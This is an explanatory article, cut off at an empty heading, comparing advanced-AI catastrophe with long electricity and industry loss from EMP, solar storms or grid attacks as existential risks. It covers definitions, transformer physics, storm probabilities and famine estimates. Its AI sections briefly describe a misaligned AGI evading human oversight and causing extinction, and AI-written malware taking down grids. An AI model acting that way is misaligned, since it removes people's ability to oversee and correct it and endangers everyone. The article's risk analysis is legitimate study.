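# AI catastrophe compared with electromagnetic pulse and infrastructure collapse as existential threats

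## What is being compared, and what makes a catastrophe existential?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. Two of the threats it covers are a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and a long loss of electricity and the industry that runs on it after a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an extreme solar storm or a coordinated attack on power grids. Researchers compare the two mainly to decide which deserves money and attention first. The answer depends heavily on which losses they count besides deaths.

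### The two threats

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics and drive harmful currents through power lines. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a high-altitude EMP (HEMP), which could cut off electricity across part of a continent. In a geomagnetic storm, matter from the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which induces currents in long power lines that are sometimes strong enough to destroy transformers. People could also attack a grid with bombs, guns or drones, or remotely with malicious software in its control systems.

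In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) treat these triggers as one problem because they all lead to the loss of electricity and industry. Extracting fossil fuels takes electricity, so when the grid stops, the fuel supply soon stops, and so do water utilities, communications, factories and freight. Farms would lose their fertiliser, and the world's stored food would last only a few months. The study includes a severe pandemic as a further trigger, since a power station cannot run if too many of its staff are ill, dead or afraid to come to work.

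Most such events would be regional. A worldwide failure would take several HEMPs in a nuclear war, a solar storm well beyond the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859, or attacks on many grids at once. Global infrastructure loss means that electricity and the industry that depends on it fail across most of the world for months or longer. Denkenberger and colleagues leave out disasters that also block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. This simplifies the problem but is a little artificial, because a nuclear war big enough to produce HEMPs around the world might well burn cities and fill the upper atmosphere with smoke.

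AI risks are more varied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts them by cause. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as creating a pathogen or attacking infrastructure, and the system may work exactly as designed. Systemic risks are harms that no single actor intends. For example, people might come to depend on AI for so much of their economic and political life that they lose any meaningful influence over the future. This loss of influence is usually called disempowerment, and it need not involve any deaths.

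*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the scholarship, describes the most discussed route to extinction, which begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. A very capable AGI whose goals did not fully match human ones might get around human oversight and alter the environment on a large scale, with human extinction as a by-product. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

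Infrastructure collapse and AI catastrophe each have several causes, but infrastructure collapse has one effect, while AI could have several. The two also overlap, since AI-written malware could bring down a grid.

### Existential and global catastrophes

"Existential" is a technical term in this field. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) graded risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. He called a harm endurable if its victims could recover or cope, and terminal if it killed them or irreversibly and severely limited what their lives could become. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade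 would qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the time dimension explicit by requiring that the harm reach all, or almost all, future generations. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value that humanity's whole future could hold. Neither philosopher limits "humanity" to *Homo sapiens*. That complicates the AI case, because machines that replaced people would also be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Whether their takeover was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether the future they produced contained what makes a future worth having.

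In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three outcomes by what becomes permanent. The first is human extinction. In the second, unrecoverable collapse, humans survive but lose civilisation. Nearly all the world's systems of government, food, water and power fail, and the survivors never rebuild an advanced society. In the third, unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but remains in a terrible form with little or no value.

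Loss of electricity matters mostly as a possible cause of permanent collapse rather than extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues think it unlikely that losing industry would directly kill everyone. In a 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and left out solar flares as too improbable. This is limited evidence against the infrastructure threat, because the list covered only extinction, and a blackout that left survivors could still end in permanent collapse. He also wrote that a fallen civilisation might not recover if its predecessors had used up the easily reached resources, though he thought permanent setbacks of this kind much less probable than sudden extinction. In 2013 he wrote that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not happen.

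An AI catastrophe could mean extinction or a permanent bad state, and the 2002 paper lists flawed superintelligence under both.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does enormous harm worldwide but from which humanity may recover. The term has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many. Grey and Segerie also use roughly 10% for catastrophic risks, and they call a risk existential if humanity could not recover. A death toll short of extinction does not by itself make a disaster existential. Because writers often confuse the terms, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* advises saying "extinction" when that is what is meant.

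*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and objects that it puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had said that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor. Still, the criticism has some force in practice, because a field that ranks threats by long-term loss can give lower priority to a famine that kills billions.

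### Ninety per cent dead, or nobody

Two hypothetical disasters show how much the two ways of counting can differ. In the first, 90% of the world's people die and the survivors rebuild within a thousand years. In the second, nobody dies, but humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems, and that future is drastically worse than the one people could have created.

The first disaster kills 7.2 billion of the about 8 billion people alive, and the second kills none. The first is the worst event in human history by death count.

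An existential-risk assessment starts from the size of the future. Bostrom's deliberately conservative estimate is that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length (10<sup>18</sup> years of life, at about a century each). Against that total, 7.2 billion deaths are less than one part in a million. If the thousand years of rebuilding are also counted as entirely lost, that adds another 10<sup>10</sup> lives, or one more part in a million. If the loss of control removes just 1% of the future's value, the loss is equivalent to 10<sup>14</sup> lives, nearly 6,000 times the loss from the first disaster, which reverses the order of the two. A loss of 1% would hardly count as drastic, and at 90% the ratio passes 500,000.

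The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, made the classic argument of this type by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He held that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only extinction destroys all the history that might have followed.

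The reversal depends on assumptions that a reader may reject. Bostrom assumes, as a simplification, that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Someone who thinks we owe much more to people alive now than to possible future people will not accept a ratio of 6,000, and may well put the 90% disaster first. Losing control to AI systems also might not be an existential catastrophe if they ran the world well and people flourished under them, unless self-government is itself a large part of what makes the future valuable.

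The example assumes that the survivors recover, and the comparison with power loss depends most on that assumption. If *q* is the chance that they never rebuild, and failing to rebuild forfeits nearly all of humanity's potential, then the expected loss from the first disaster is about *q* times that potential. The two disasters are therefore roughly equal whenever *q* matches the share of value that the loss of control destroys. At *q* = 1%, for example, the expected loss is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, the same as from an AI disaster that removes 1% of the future's value. On this way of counting, the 7.2 billion deaths affect the ranking mostly through their effect on *q*.

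One could call the blackout an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because the odds of a good future have dropped, or only much later, if recovery has failed. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define the term by the prospects at the time or by the eventual outcome, and whether to measure lost potential or lost expected value. The choice makes little difference for extinction, which rules out recovery, but it can determine whether a collapse with uncertain recovery counts as existential.

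### Who makes the comparison

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces existential risk studies back only about two decades and divides the field into three overlapping waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond present human limits. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the far future. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses more on how global systems fail than on ethics. Infrastructure loss fits into the third wave, but the method of comparing it with AI by the share of long-term value lost comes from the second.

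The study by Denkenberger and colleagues appears to be the only one that compares the two threats directly in numbers. Its first listed affiliation is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that works on how to feed people through global catastrophes. The researchers chose AGI safety as the comparison because others had judged AGI the greatest existential risk, and because it received more money than any other such risk from philanthropic organisations linked to the existential-risk community (counting all funders, biosecurity received more). They also wanted a familiar comparison because units of long-term value mean little on their own. They argued that if preparing for the loss of industry could be as cost-effective as AGI safety, it would have a strong claim to those funders' support. ALLFED has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which doesn't make the study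 wrong but is a good reason to look closely at its inputs.

Congress set up the US EMP Commission to assess the threat of an EMP attack on the United States, which is a question about one country's survival, not humanity's long-term potential.

### From trigger to long-term loss

Comparing the threats means following each through the same five steps.

| Step | Loss of electricity and industry | AI catastrophe |
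|---|---|---|
| Trigger | HEMP, geomagnetic storm, cyber or physical attack | Misalignment, misuse or gradual loss of control |
| Extent of failure | How much of the world loses power, and for how long | How much control people lose, or how far the harm spreads |
| Deaths | Mostly from hunger and the failure of basic services | Anywhere from none to everyone |
| Recovery | Whether survivors rebuild industry and government | Whether anyone survives and can regain control |
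| Long-term loss | The share of humanity's potential that is gone for good | The same |

The existential risk from power loss, meaning the chance of an unrecoverable collapse, is the chance of a trigger, times the chance that the trigger causes a global and lasting failure, times the chance that humanity never recovers from that failure. With invented figures of 10%, 50% and 5%, the result is 0.25%. Halving any one of the three halves the result, so a dispute about recovery can matter as much as a dispute about solar storms. Deaths affect the result only through the chance of recovery, since rebuilding would be harder in a world that has lost most of its engineers and farmers.

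Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that even if civilisation recovered from losing industry, the trauma could make later disasters, such as a global totalitarian state, more likely. They also describe the loss of industry as an existential risk factor, a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Their reason is that a world without working industry would be much less able to coordinate against other dangers.

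## How much of the power grid could fail, and for how long?

Large blackouts happen fairly often, and engineers usually end them within a day or two. Global infrastructure loss would require an outage that lasts for months. That could happen only if the grid lost equipment that takes months or years to replace, or if the damage were so widespread that engineers could not restart what was left.

### How a pulse or a storm harms a grid

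A HEMP has three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. E1 arrives first and is extremely short. It rises in 2.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst spot on the ground, according to *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, Power Magazine's account of a 2019 study by the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Cables act as antennas for E1 and carry a surge into the electronics they connect to, and the pulse also strikes electronics directly. The equipment at risk includes control systems, communications and protective relays, which detect a fault and disconnect the line before the fault can cause damage. E2 resembles lightning, and EPRI does not expect it to harm the transmission system.

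E3 is far weaker but can last for minutes. The part that matters most for transformers is the "heave", which the EMP Commission explains in *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017). Hot, electrically charged debris from the explosion streams down the Earth's magnetic field lines and heats a patch of the upper atmosphere. The patch expands and rises, carrying charged particles across the magnetic field. This motion drives large currents high above the ground, which disturb the magnetic field at the surface. The disturbance induces an electric field in the ground, whose strength depends on how well the rock conducts electricity to a depth of hundreds of kilometres.

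A geomagnetic storm produces a similar electric field in a different way. An explosion on the sun can throw out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of up to tens of billions of tons of magnetised plasma, at up to 3,000 kilometres per second (Roodman, 2015, *Geomagnetic Storms*). If the cloud hits the Earth with its magnetic field pointing the right way, it bends and shakes the Earth's field for hours or days. A storm has nothing like E1, so it has little effect on electronics on the ground, but it can damage the satellites that utilities increasingly use to coordinate their equipment.

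From here the two threats work the same way. The voltage from the electric field adds up along a power line, so a field of 10 volts per kilometre produces 2,000 volts along a 200-kilometre line. The line normally carries hundreds of thousands of volts, but that voltage reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. The induced voltage keeps the same direction for seconds or minutes, and a long line offers little resistance to a steady current. If the whole circuit had a resistance of 10 ohms (an invented figure), 200 amperes would flow along the line, down through the transformers at each end and back through the ground.

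Those transformers are the weak point. A transformer raises or lowers voltage using two coils wound around a steel core, which can hold roughly the magnetic field that normal operation produces. A steady extra current pushes the core past that limit, or saturates it. The magnetic field then strays into the surrounding wires and metal, where it creates hot spots that can burn the insulation. A saturated transformer also distorts the current passing through it and absorbs a lot of reactive power, which a grid needs to hold its voltage steady. When many transformers saturate at once, the voltage across a whole region can collapse before any of them has time to overheat.

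### A grid that trips and a grid that breaks

Voltage collapse and overheating have very different consequences. In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm brought down Québec's grid in just over a minute, and engineers had restored 83% of the power nine hours later, according to Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms*. The grid also lost two large transformers. *Coming Down to Earth* (Roodman 2015) points out that this happened because, as the grid failed, hydroelectric dams briefly forced their output into transformers that could no longer pass it on, not because storm currents burned them out.

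Ramsis Girgis and Kiran Vedante, engineers at the transformer manufacturer ABB, argue that what happened in Québec is typical. The distortion from a storm appears almost instantly, but damaging heat takes minutes or even hours to build up. Protective equipment should therefore disconnect a transformer before it burns. On this view, a big storm might black out a very large area, but the blackout would protect the equipment, and operators could switch the grid back on once the storm passed.

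If the transformers do burn, the outlook is much worse. High-voltage transformers are at least the size of a garage, they are built to order, and there are few spares. Each takes months to make, and Roodman notes that losing hundreds could leave manufacturers with a years-long backlog. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Infrastructure Vulnerabilities* says that utilities rarely lose one of these units, but recovery takes months when they have no spare.

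Roodman found contradictory evidence on whether storms destroy transformers. The tests are mostly reassuring. In the early 1990s, Japanese engineers ran 200 amperes through a scaled-down model of a vulnerable design. Its temperature rose by 110 degrees Celsius over 20 to 30 minutes and then stabilised, and the engineers judged the effect on its working life to be small. Finnish and Canadian engineers got similar results with full-size units. But the test currents were steady, unlike those in a real storm, and the Finnish transformer was new and carried no normal load.

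Some real transformers have fared worse. The 1989 storm disabled several at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and the shutdown came ten days after the storm. Electrically resistant rock and the nearby ocean make the site unusually exposed. After a storm in 2003, eight transformers in South Africa deteriorated and failed over weeks or months, though engineers had thought the country was too close to the equator to be at risk. John Kappenman, a consultant who has long warned about geomagnetic storms, charted US transformer failures by year and found that they jumped after the storms of 1982 and 1989.

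Girgis and Vedante blame old designs and poor construction for such cases. They may be right, but their model is proprietary, and Roodman objects that the public would have to trust a manufacturer's assurances about its own products. He suggests instead that a moderate current may be more dangerous than a huge one, because it can damage insulation without triggering a protective shutdown. An extreme storm might then cause hundreds of transformer failures over the following year, many of them at middle latitudes. The harm would depend on whether manufacturers could replace the transformers as fast as they failed.

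A grid can also stay down for a long time even if most of its transformers are intact. Engineers normally restart a dead area using power from a neighbouring area. If the dead area is too large for that, they need "black start" generators, such as hydroelectric plants, which can start without outside power. They then reconnect customers and power stations a block at a time. This work depends on communications, transport and fuel, which themselves depend on electricity. Local emergency supplies generally last less than 72 hours.

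### The dispute over HEMP

The EMP Commission gave the pessimistic account in its first executive report in 2004. Popik (2013), in *Government Emergency Actions on Electromagnetic Pulse Threats*, reproduces the report's section on electric power. The Commission thought that a single attack might well degrade at least 70% of US electrical service in an instant, and that recovery would take months to years. It argued that the first pulse, E1, would damage the relays and controls that protect the grid, leaving transformers connected when E3 drives large currents into them. Fragile grids might therefore fail to protect themselves through the kind of automatic shutdown that saved most of Québec's equipment. The Commission published a further report, *Critical National Infrastructures*, in 2008, and in *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017) it still held that a country with only a few nuclear weapons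 could do widespread and long-lasting damage to US infrastructure.

EPRI began its own three-year study with 63 US utilities in 2016. An early analysis of heating from E3 alone found 3 to 14 transformers at potential risk, according to T&D World's *EPRI Research Finds Limited Impact to Transformers from E3 Electromagnetic Pulse*. The Commission replied that EPRI and others had underestimated the strength of E3 by at least a factor of three.

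The Commission based its own figure on Soviet measurements of the magnetic disturbance on the ground during two high-altitude nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1962. It calculated the electric field that such a disturbance would induce in poorly conducting ground, then scaled the result up to 66 volts per kilometre because the instruments were not where the effect was greatest. Heave is stronger nearer the magnetic equator, so the Commission raised the figure to 85 for the southern part of the contiguous United States. It did not claim that 85 was the absolute worst case.

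William Graham, who had chaired the Commission, and its chief of staff, Peter Vincent Pry, attacked EPRI's work in The Washington Times (2017) as "junk science" designed to help utilities avoid regulation. They argued that very small faults had caused enormous blackouts, such as the one in 2003 that began when a power line touched a tree branch and left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A HEMP, they said, would cause millions of faults at once. This is good evidence that a grid is easy to bring down, but much weaker evidence about how long it would stay down, since by their own account the 2003 blackout lasted a day.

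In its main report, published in April 2019, EPRI considered E1 pulses of 25,000 and 50,000 volts per metre, using a Los Alamos National Laboratory model for the first. It estimated that the weaker pulse could damage or disrupt a relay at about 5% of the transmission line terminals in one of the country's interconnected grids, and the stronger pulse at about 15%. For E3, it used a peak of 35 volts per kilometre, also from Los Alamos. EPRI concluded that the voltage could collapse across a region, but it did not expect a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

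In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019), who led the work, made that conclusion conditional, expecting recovery to resemble that from earlier blackouts "if E1 hardening measures are employed". Two years earlier, Graham and Pry had written that the US grid was unhardened, with few exceptions. EPRI also said that its finding on E1 was not conclusive, because it didn't know how damaged relays would behave in a real event or how harm to generator controls would affect the grid over time. Horton told the EPRI Journal, in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, that EPRI had studied only the transmission system and that a HEMP "would hit everything".

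The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, published a rebuttal to EPRI in OTH Journal in August 2019. The task force accused EPRI of choosing burst heights and locations that weaken the pulse, and of assuming that an enemy would use only one weapon. It also pointed out that when the Commission injected surges into relays, they malfunctioned or broke at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's relays malfunctioned at 15,000 to 80,000 volts. The difference was hard to explain because EPRI had not named the models it tested. The task force also objected to EPRI calling a 5% loss of line terminals moderate, because that would mean failures at thousands of points at once.

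Brouillette (2021), writing as US energy secretary in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities*, later recommended testing equipment against an E3 heave of up to 50 volts per kilometre. He set the benchmarks at twice the threat his department then assessed, to allow for errors in the models and for future weapons. The assessed threat was therefore 25 volts per kilometre, less than EPRI had assumed and less than a third of the Commission's 85, though the Commission's figure applies further south than the benchmark, which is for 40 degrees north.

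EPRI tested the new benchmark in its *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022). Because Brouillette had not specified how the field would vary from place to place, EPRI took that pattern from the Commission. It simulated one burst over each of 11 locations, calculated the current through every transformer in its model of the US grid, and fed each current into 89 models of how transformers heat up, keeping the hottest result. The burst over the worst location put 8 transformers at potential risk of heat damage.

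EPRI also reran its 2019 scenario, which used the Los Alamos field, with the enlarged set of models. It found 49 transformers at risk, about six times as many as in the other scenario, although the field peaked at 35 volts per kilometre instead of 50. The Los Alamos field covered a much larger area and changed direction over time, whereas the other field's peak covered only about 1,000 square kilometres. Years of argument over the peak value had neglected these differences, which mattered at least as much. A single transformer design accounted for most of the increase over the original 2019 result, so the count also depends on how common that design is.

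EPRI concluded that it was unlikely that hundreds of large transformers would fail immediately. Its argument about transformer heating is the stronger one, because it modelled the heating in detail and made mostly severe assumptions. For example, it assumed that the grid stayed up throughout, which keeps the transformers loaded and hot. But in this study EPRI did not test the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre or more than one burst, and it did not model how losing even 49 transformers would affect the rest of the system.

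The Commission's case is strongest on E1. EPRI's optimism about recovery depends on protection that utilities have mostly not installed, and EPRI had not yet examined power stations or local distribution when it reached that conclusion. Both sides have interests in the outcome. EPRI's members account for about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States, according to its *Written Testimony* to the Senate, and they would have to pay for new protection or recover the cost from customers. Graham was also a director of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, which campaigns for that protection. A regional blackout is very likely after a HEMP. Its length would depend mainly on how much electronic equipment E1 destroys, which nobody has tested on a working grid.

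### How likely is an extreme storm?

The Carrington event of 1859 is the storm most often used as a benchmark. It produced auroras as far south as San Salvador and disrupted telegraphs but did little other harm. Scientists compare storms by the disturbance storm time index (Dst), which measures in nanoteslas how far the Earth's magnetic field drops at low latitudes. Estimates for 1859 centre on −850, while the 1989 storm reached −589, the record since measurements began in 1957. Carrington was about 1.4 times as strong as the 1989 storm on this measure, and Roodman considers twice the strength of modern storms a conservative upper limit.

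He reached a similar figure for the near miss of July 2012, when a coronal mass ejection left the far side of the sun and passed through the Earth's orbit about four months ahead of the planet. It would have hit if it had erupted a couple of weeks earlier or later. A NASA probe in its path measured it. Researchers estimated that a hit would have produced a Dst between −480 and −1,182, depending on how the magnetic fields lined up. The worst of those figures is again twice the 1989 record. The same team found in a later simulation that the electric fields on the ground might have been comparable to or slightly larger than those of 1989 and 2003.

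Kappenman's scenario is far more severe. He argued that a once-in-a-century storm could be ten times as strong as the 1989 storm and would put 365 of some 2,146 high-voltage transformers in the United States at risk of permanent damage. By his estimate, 130 million people lived in the affected regions. The factor of ten compares how fast the magnetic field changes, which determines the induced voltage. Kappenman divided 4,800 nanoteslas per minute, for a storm in Sweden in 1921, by 479 for Québec in 1989.

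Roodman traced the larger number to a mistake. Kappenman had derived it from a report of 20 volts per kilometre in a Swedish telegraph line. That report went back to David Stenquist, a telegraph engineer who worked out the voltage in 1925 from which wires had melted. Copper wires had melted and iron ones had not, which put the field between 6.3 and 20 volts per kilometre. Stenquist settled on 10, but later writers reported his upper limit as a measurement. Correcting this halves Kappenman's figure, to about 2,500 nanoteslas per minute.

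The comparison also set one extreme reading from 1921 against a regional figure for 1989. Single stations recorded 1,994 in Denmark in 1989 and 2,688 in Sweden in 1982. When single-station readings are compared, the 1921 storm may have been no stronger than those of the 1980s. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, was also unconvinced by Kappenman's worst case, though it thought severe damage was possible and noted that nobody had done a rigorous risk assessment.

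The most widely quoted estimate, from a 2012 paper by Pete Riley, puts the chance of another Carrington event at 12% per decade. In a further post for Open Philanthropy, the funder that had commissioned his review, Roodman criticized the shape of the curve Riley used to extrapolate beyond the storms observed so far. Riley assumed a power law without testing it, and he gave no margin of error. A power law implies many more extreme storms than an exponential curve does. Suppose all storms have a strength of at least 100, and half exceed 200. If they follow an exponential curve, the share halves again with every further 100 points, so a quarter exceed 300. If they follow a power law, it halves again only when the strength doubles, so a quarter exceed 400.

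Roodman fitted two curves to the 373 storms between 1957 and 2014: a power law and a more flexible curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. There were about 64.6 storms a decade. If each has a chance *x* of reaching Carrington strength, the chance of at least one doing so in a decade is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>64.6</sup>. The power law gives *x* = 0.3%, or 17.6% per decade, while the flexible curve, which fits the largest storms better, gives *x* = 0.005%, or 0.33% per decade.

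| Estimate | Event | Chance per decade | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Carrington-strength storm | 12% | 1.3% |
| Roodman, power law | Carrington-strength storm | 17.6% (9.4–31.8%) | 1.9% |
| Roodman, flexible curve | Carrington-strength storm | 0.33% (0–4.0%) | 0.03% |
| Kappenman | Storm that destroys transformers worldwide | 5–10% | 0.5–1% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The yearly figures for Riley and Roodman and the ten-year figure for Kappenman are conversions that assume a constant risk. Roodman admits that his central estimate, 0.33% per decade, looks low. It implies only about a 6.6% chance of a Carrington event in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, and one happened in that time. The upper end of his range, 4% per decade, is probably the safer figure for planning, and he considers it high enough to worry about if such a storm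 could cause a long blackout.

Roodman's data cover less than six decades of the sun's behaviour, and he cautions against assuming that we have seen most of what it can do. Tree rings from 774/5 and 993/4 show sudden jumps in radioactive carbon, which most researchers attribute to bursts of solar particles far larger than any that instruments have recorded. These jumps make it hard to treat the 1859 storm as the sun's limit, but they don't show how strong the accompanying geomagnetic storms were, because the carbon is evidence of radiation and not of the magnetic disturbance that drives currents through power lines.

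HEMP has no comparable record because no country has ever used one to attack another's grid, so any annual probability is a judgement about war and deterrence. Brouillette said his benchmarks do not specify the level of risk, and Coefficient Giving lists the likelihood of an attack among the questions it has not answered.

### How far would the failure spread?

A single HEMP can affect a circle of around 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States and about 5% of the world's land. The pulse weakens away from the centre, so much of that area would get less than the peak. A geomagnetic storm disturbs the magnetic field of the whole planet, but the rapid changes that threaten power lines are mainly a problem at high latitudes. Even Kappenman's scenario for the United States concentrates the most extreme changes in a band about 350 miles wide. Heave from a HEMP is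 instead stronger at lower latitudes, with the Commission's estimates running from 38 volts per kilometre in Alaska to 102 near Hawaii.

The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about two decades, and it caused no large blackout. Secure the Grid's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), a campaign document, claims that a device protecting a transformer from induced currents activated more than a dozen times at one US substation on the night of the storm. That suggests strong currents reached the substation, but we can't tell whether the transformer would have failed without the device.

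In April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds after voltages on the grid rose out of control, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. India's blackout of July 2012, which Graham and Pry describe as the largest in history, affected 670 million people and lasted about two days. A grid can therefore fail across a whole country and recover quickly. But in both blackouts the grid's large equipment survived and engineers could still communicate, so they are a poor guide to recovery after a HEMP.

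Global infrastructure loss would require much more than any of these. A storm would have to damage transformers well outside the high latitudes, and more of them than the world's spares and factories could replace. Kappenman believes a worst-case storm could do this. Roodman doubts it but cannot rule it out, and the South African failures suggest that lower latitudes may not be safe. A storm that ruined transformers only in Canada and northern Europe would be a disaster there, but countries that still had power could build and ship replacements.

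A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could cause a worldwide grid failure only if weapons were detonated over several continents. The probability of such a failure is therefore roughly the probability of a large nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the damage would persist despite repair help from any undamaged countries. To cause a lasting failure, a cyberattack on many grids at once would have to break equipment or lock operators out for months, because operators can switch the power back on if it has only tripped.

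## How many people would die if the power stayed off?

A blackout that lasted for months would kill mainly through hunger, unsafe water and untreated illness. The death toll would depend on how much food remained, whether it reached people and how soon engineers restored power. The best-known estimate, that nine in ten Americans would die within a year, rests on much weaker evidence than its fame suggests, and later models suggest the answer is more complicated.

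### Where the nine-in-ten figure comes from

On 10 July 2008, William Graham presented the EMP Commission's new report, *Critical National Infrastructures*, to a committee of the House of Representatives. Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who had asked for the hearing, described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before its publication. In it, a nuclear missile launched from a ship explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down infrastructure across the United States. A year later, 90% of the population is dead, and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. In the hills of North Carolina, where the story takes place, 80% have died. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

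Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range," according to the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Most Americans no longer produce their own food, so he based his reasoning on a time when they did. He thought a mostly rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the country's 300 million. He acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country that size losing its infrastructure.

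This is a historical comparison, not a model. In that answer, Graham gave no figures for food stocks or harvests and did not say how deaths would mount over the year. His answer also left out food from abroad, people moving towards farmland, rationing and repairs. A toll of 90% is plausible only if none of these prevents many deaths.

Pry (2015), the Commission's chief of staff, later gave the figure its familiar wording. In *The EMP Threat*, his written statement for a House hearing, he warned that an EMP or an extreme solar storm could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and societal collapse. He assumed a national blackout of months or years that also brought down communications, transport, banking, food and water. He gave 90% as an upper limit, without a central estimate, and cited no source for it.

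Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic-pulse catastrophe* (2016) quotes a Wall Street Journal op-ed that attributed almost the same sentence, without the qualifier "up to", to testimony from 2014. The advocacy group High Frontier retold the exchange between Bartlett and Graham in *First Truths* (2016).

There may be another origin besides the novel. In July 2015 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that the Commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with the question. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, he said there were essentially two estimates, one that two-thirds of Americans would die within a year or so and one that 90% would. He gave no method for either. In a country of 310 million, the lower estimate leaves about 103 million survivors and the higher one 31 million.

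None of the three men cited a model. Judging by their testimony, the figure rests on a novelist's scenario and the Commission chairman's opinion that it was about right. His opinion deserves some weight because he had worked on EMP for more than 45 years, but his expertise was in engineering and physics, not famine.

Pry also called these threats existential, but they would not be existential in the sense that existential-risk researchers use. Ninety per cent of 310 million people is 279 million, or about 3.5% of the world's population. Those deaths would be appalling, but on their own they would fall short of the 10% threshold that some researchers set for a global catastrophe.

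### How a blackout cuts off food

Companies can usually work around a failure at one point in a supply chain, such as a closed factory. A blackout is harder to deal with because it stops several processes at once. Ivanov (2022) simulated this in *Blackout and supply chains*. Modern companies also hold small stocks and buy from distant suppliers. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of extreme risks, cites a suggestion that a severe solar storm would set off panic buying of petrol, bottled water and non-perishable food. Graham estimated that an average American city has about three days' supply of food.

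*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to model all this. It uses a system-dynamics model, which simulates how quantities such as fuel or food stocks rise and fall as the parts of a system affect each other. The model links the food supply to five infrastructures: the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce. These links matter because a shortage in one place quickly causes shortages elsewhere. For example, drivers who cannot find food may stop coming to work, which further reduces food deliveries.

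The researchers checked the model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela and concluded that it had predictive validity. They then simulated two much worse events in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which engineers take a few weeks or months to restore. Food consumption drops substantially, but there are probably still enough calories for everyone if people share them fairly. In the second, a HEMP hits most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine.

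These results support Graham and Pry's claim that a year without power could cause mass hunger even in a rich farming country. They do not support any particular death toll, because the model tracks food supply rather than deaths. The HEMP scenario also assumes a year-long recovery, which the power industry's researchers dispute. Venezuela is a limited test because its blackouts lasted days at a time. A good match there shows that the model captures the early stages of a breakdown, but it is little evidence of the model's accuracy for the ninth or tenth month.

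The cyberattack result depends on fair distribution of food, which would be difficult in the modeled conditions. Officials would have to find the food, decide who gets it and move it while communications and fuel supplies were failing.

### Harvests without industry

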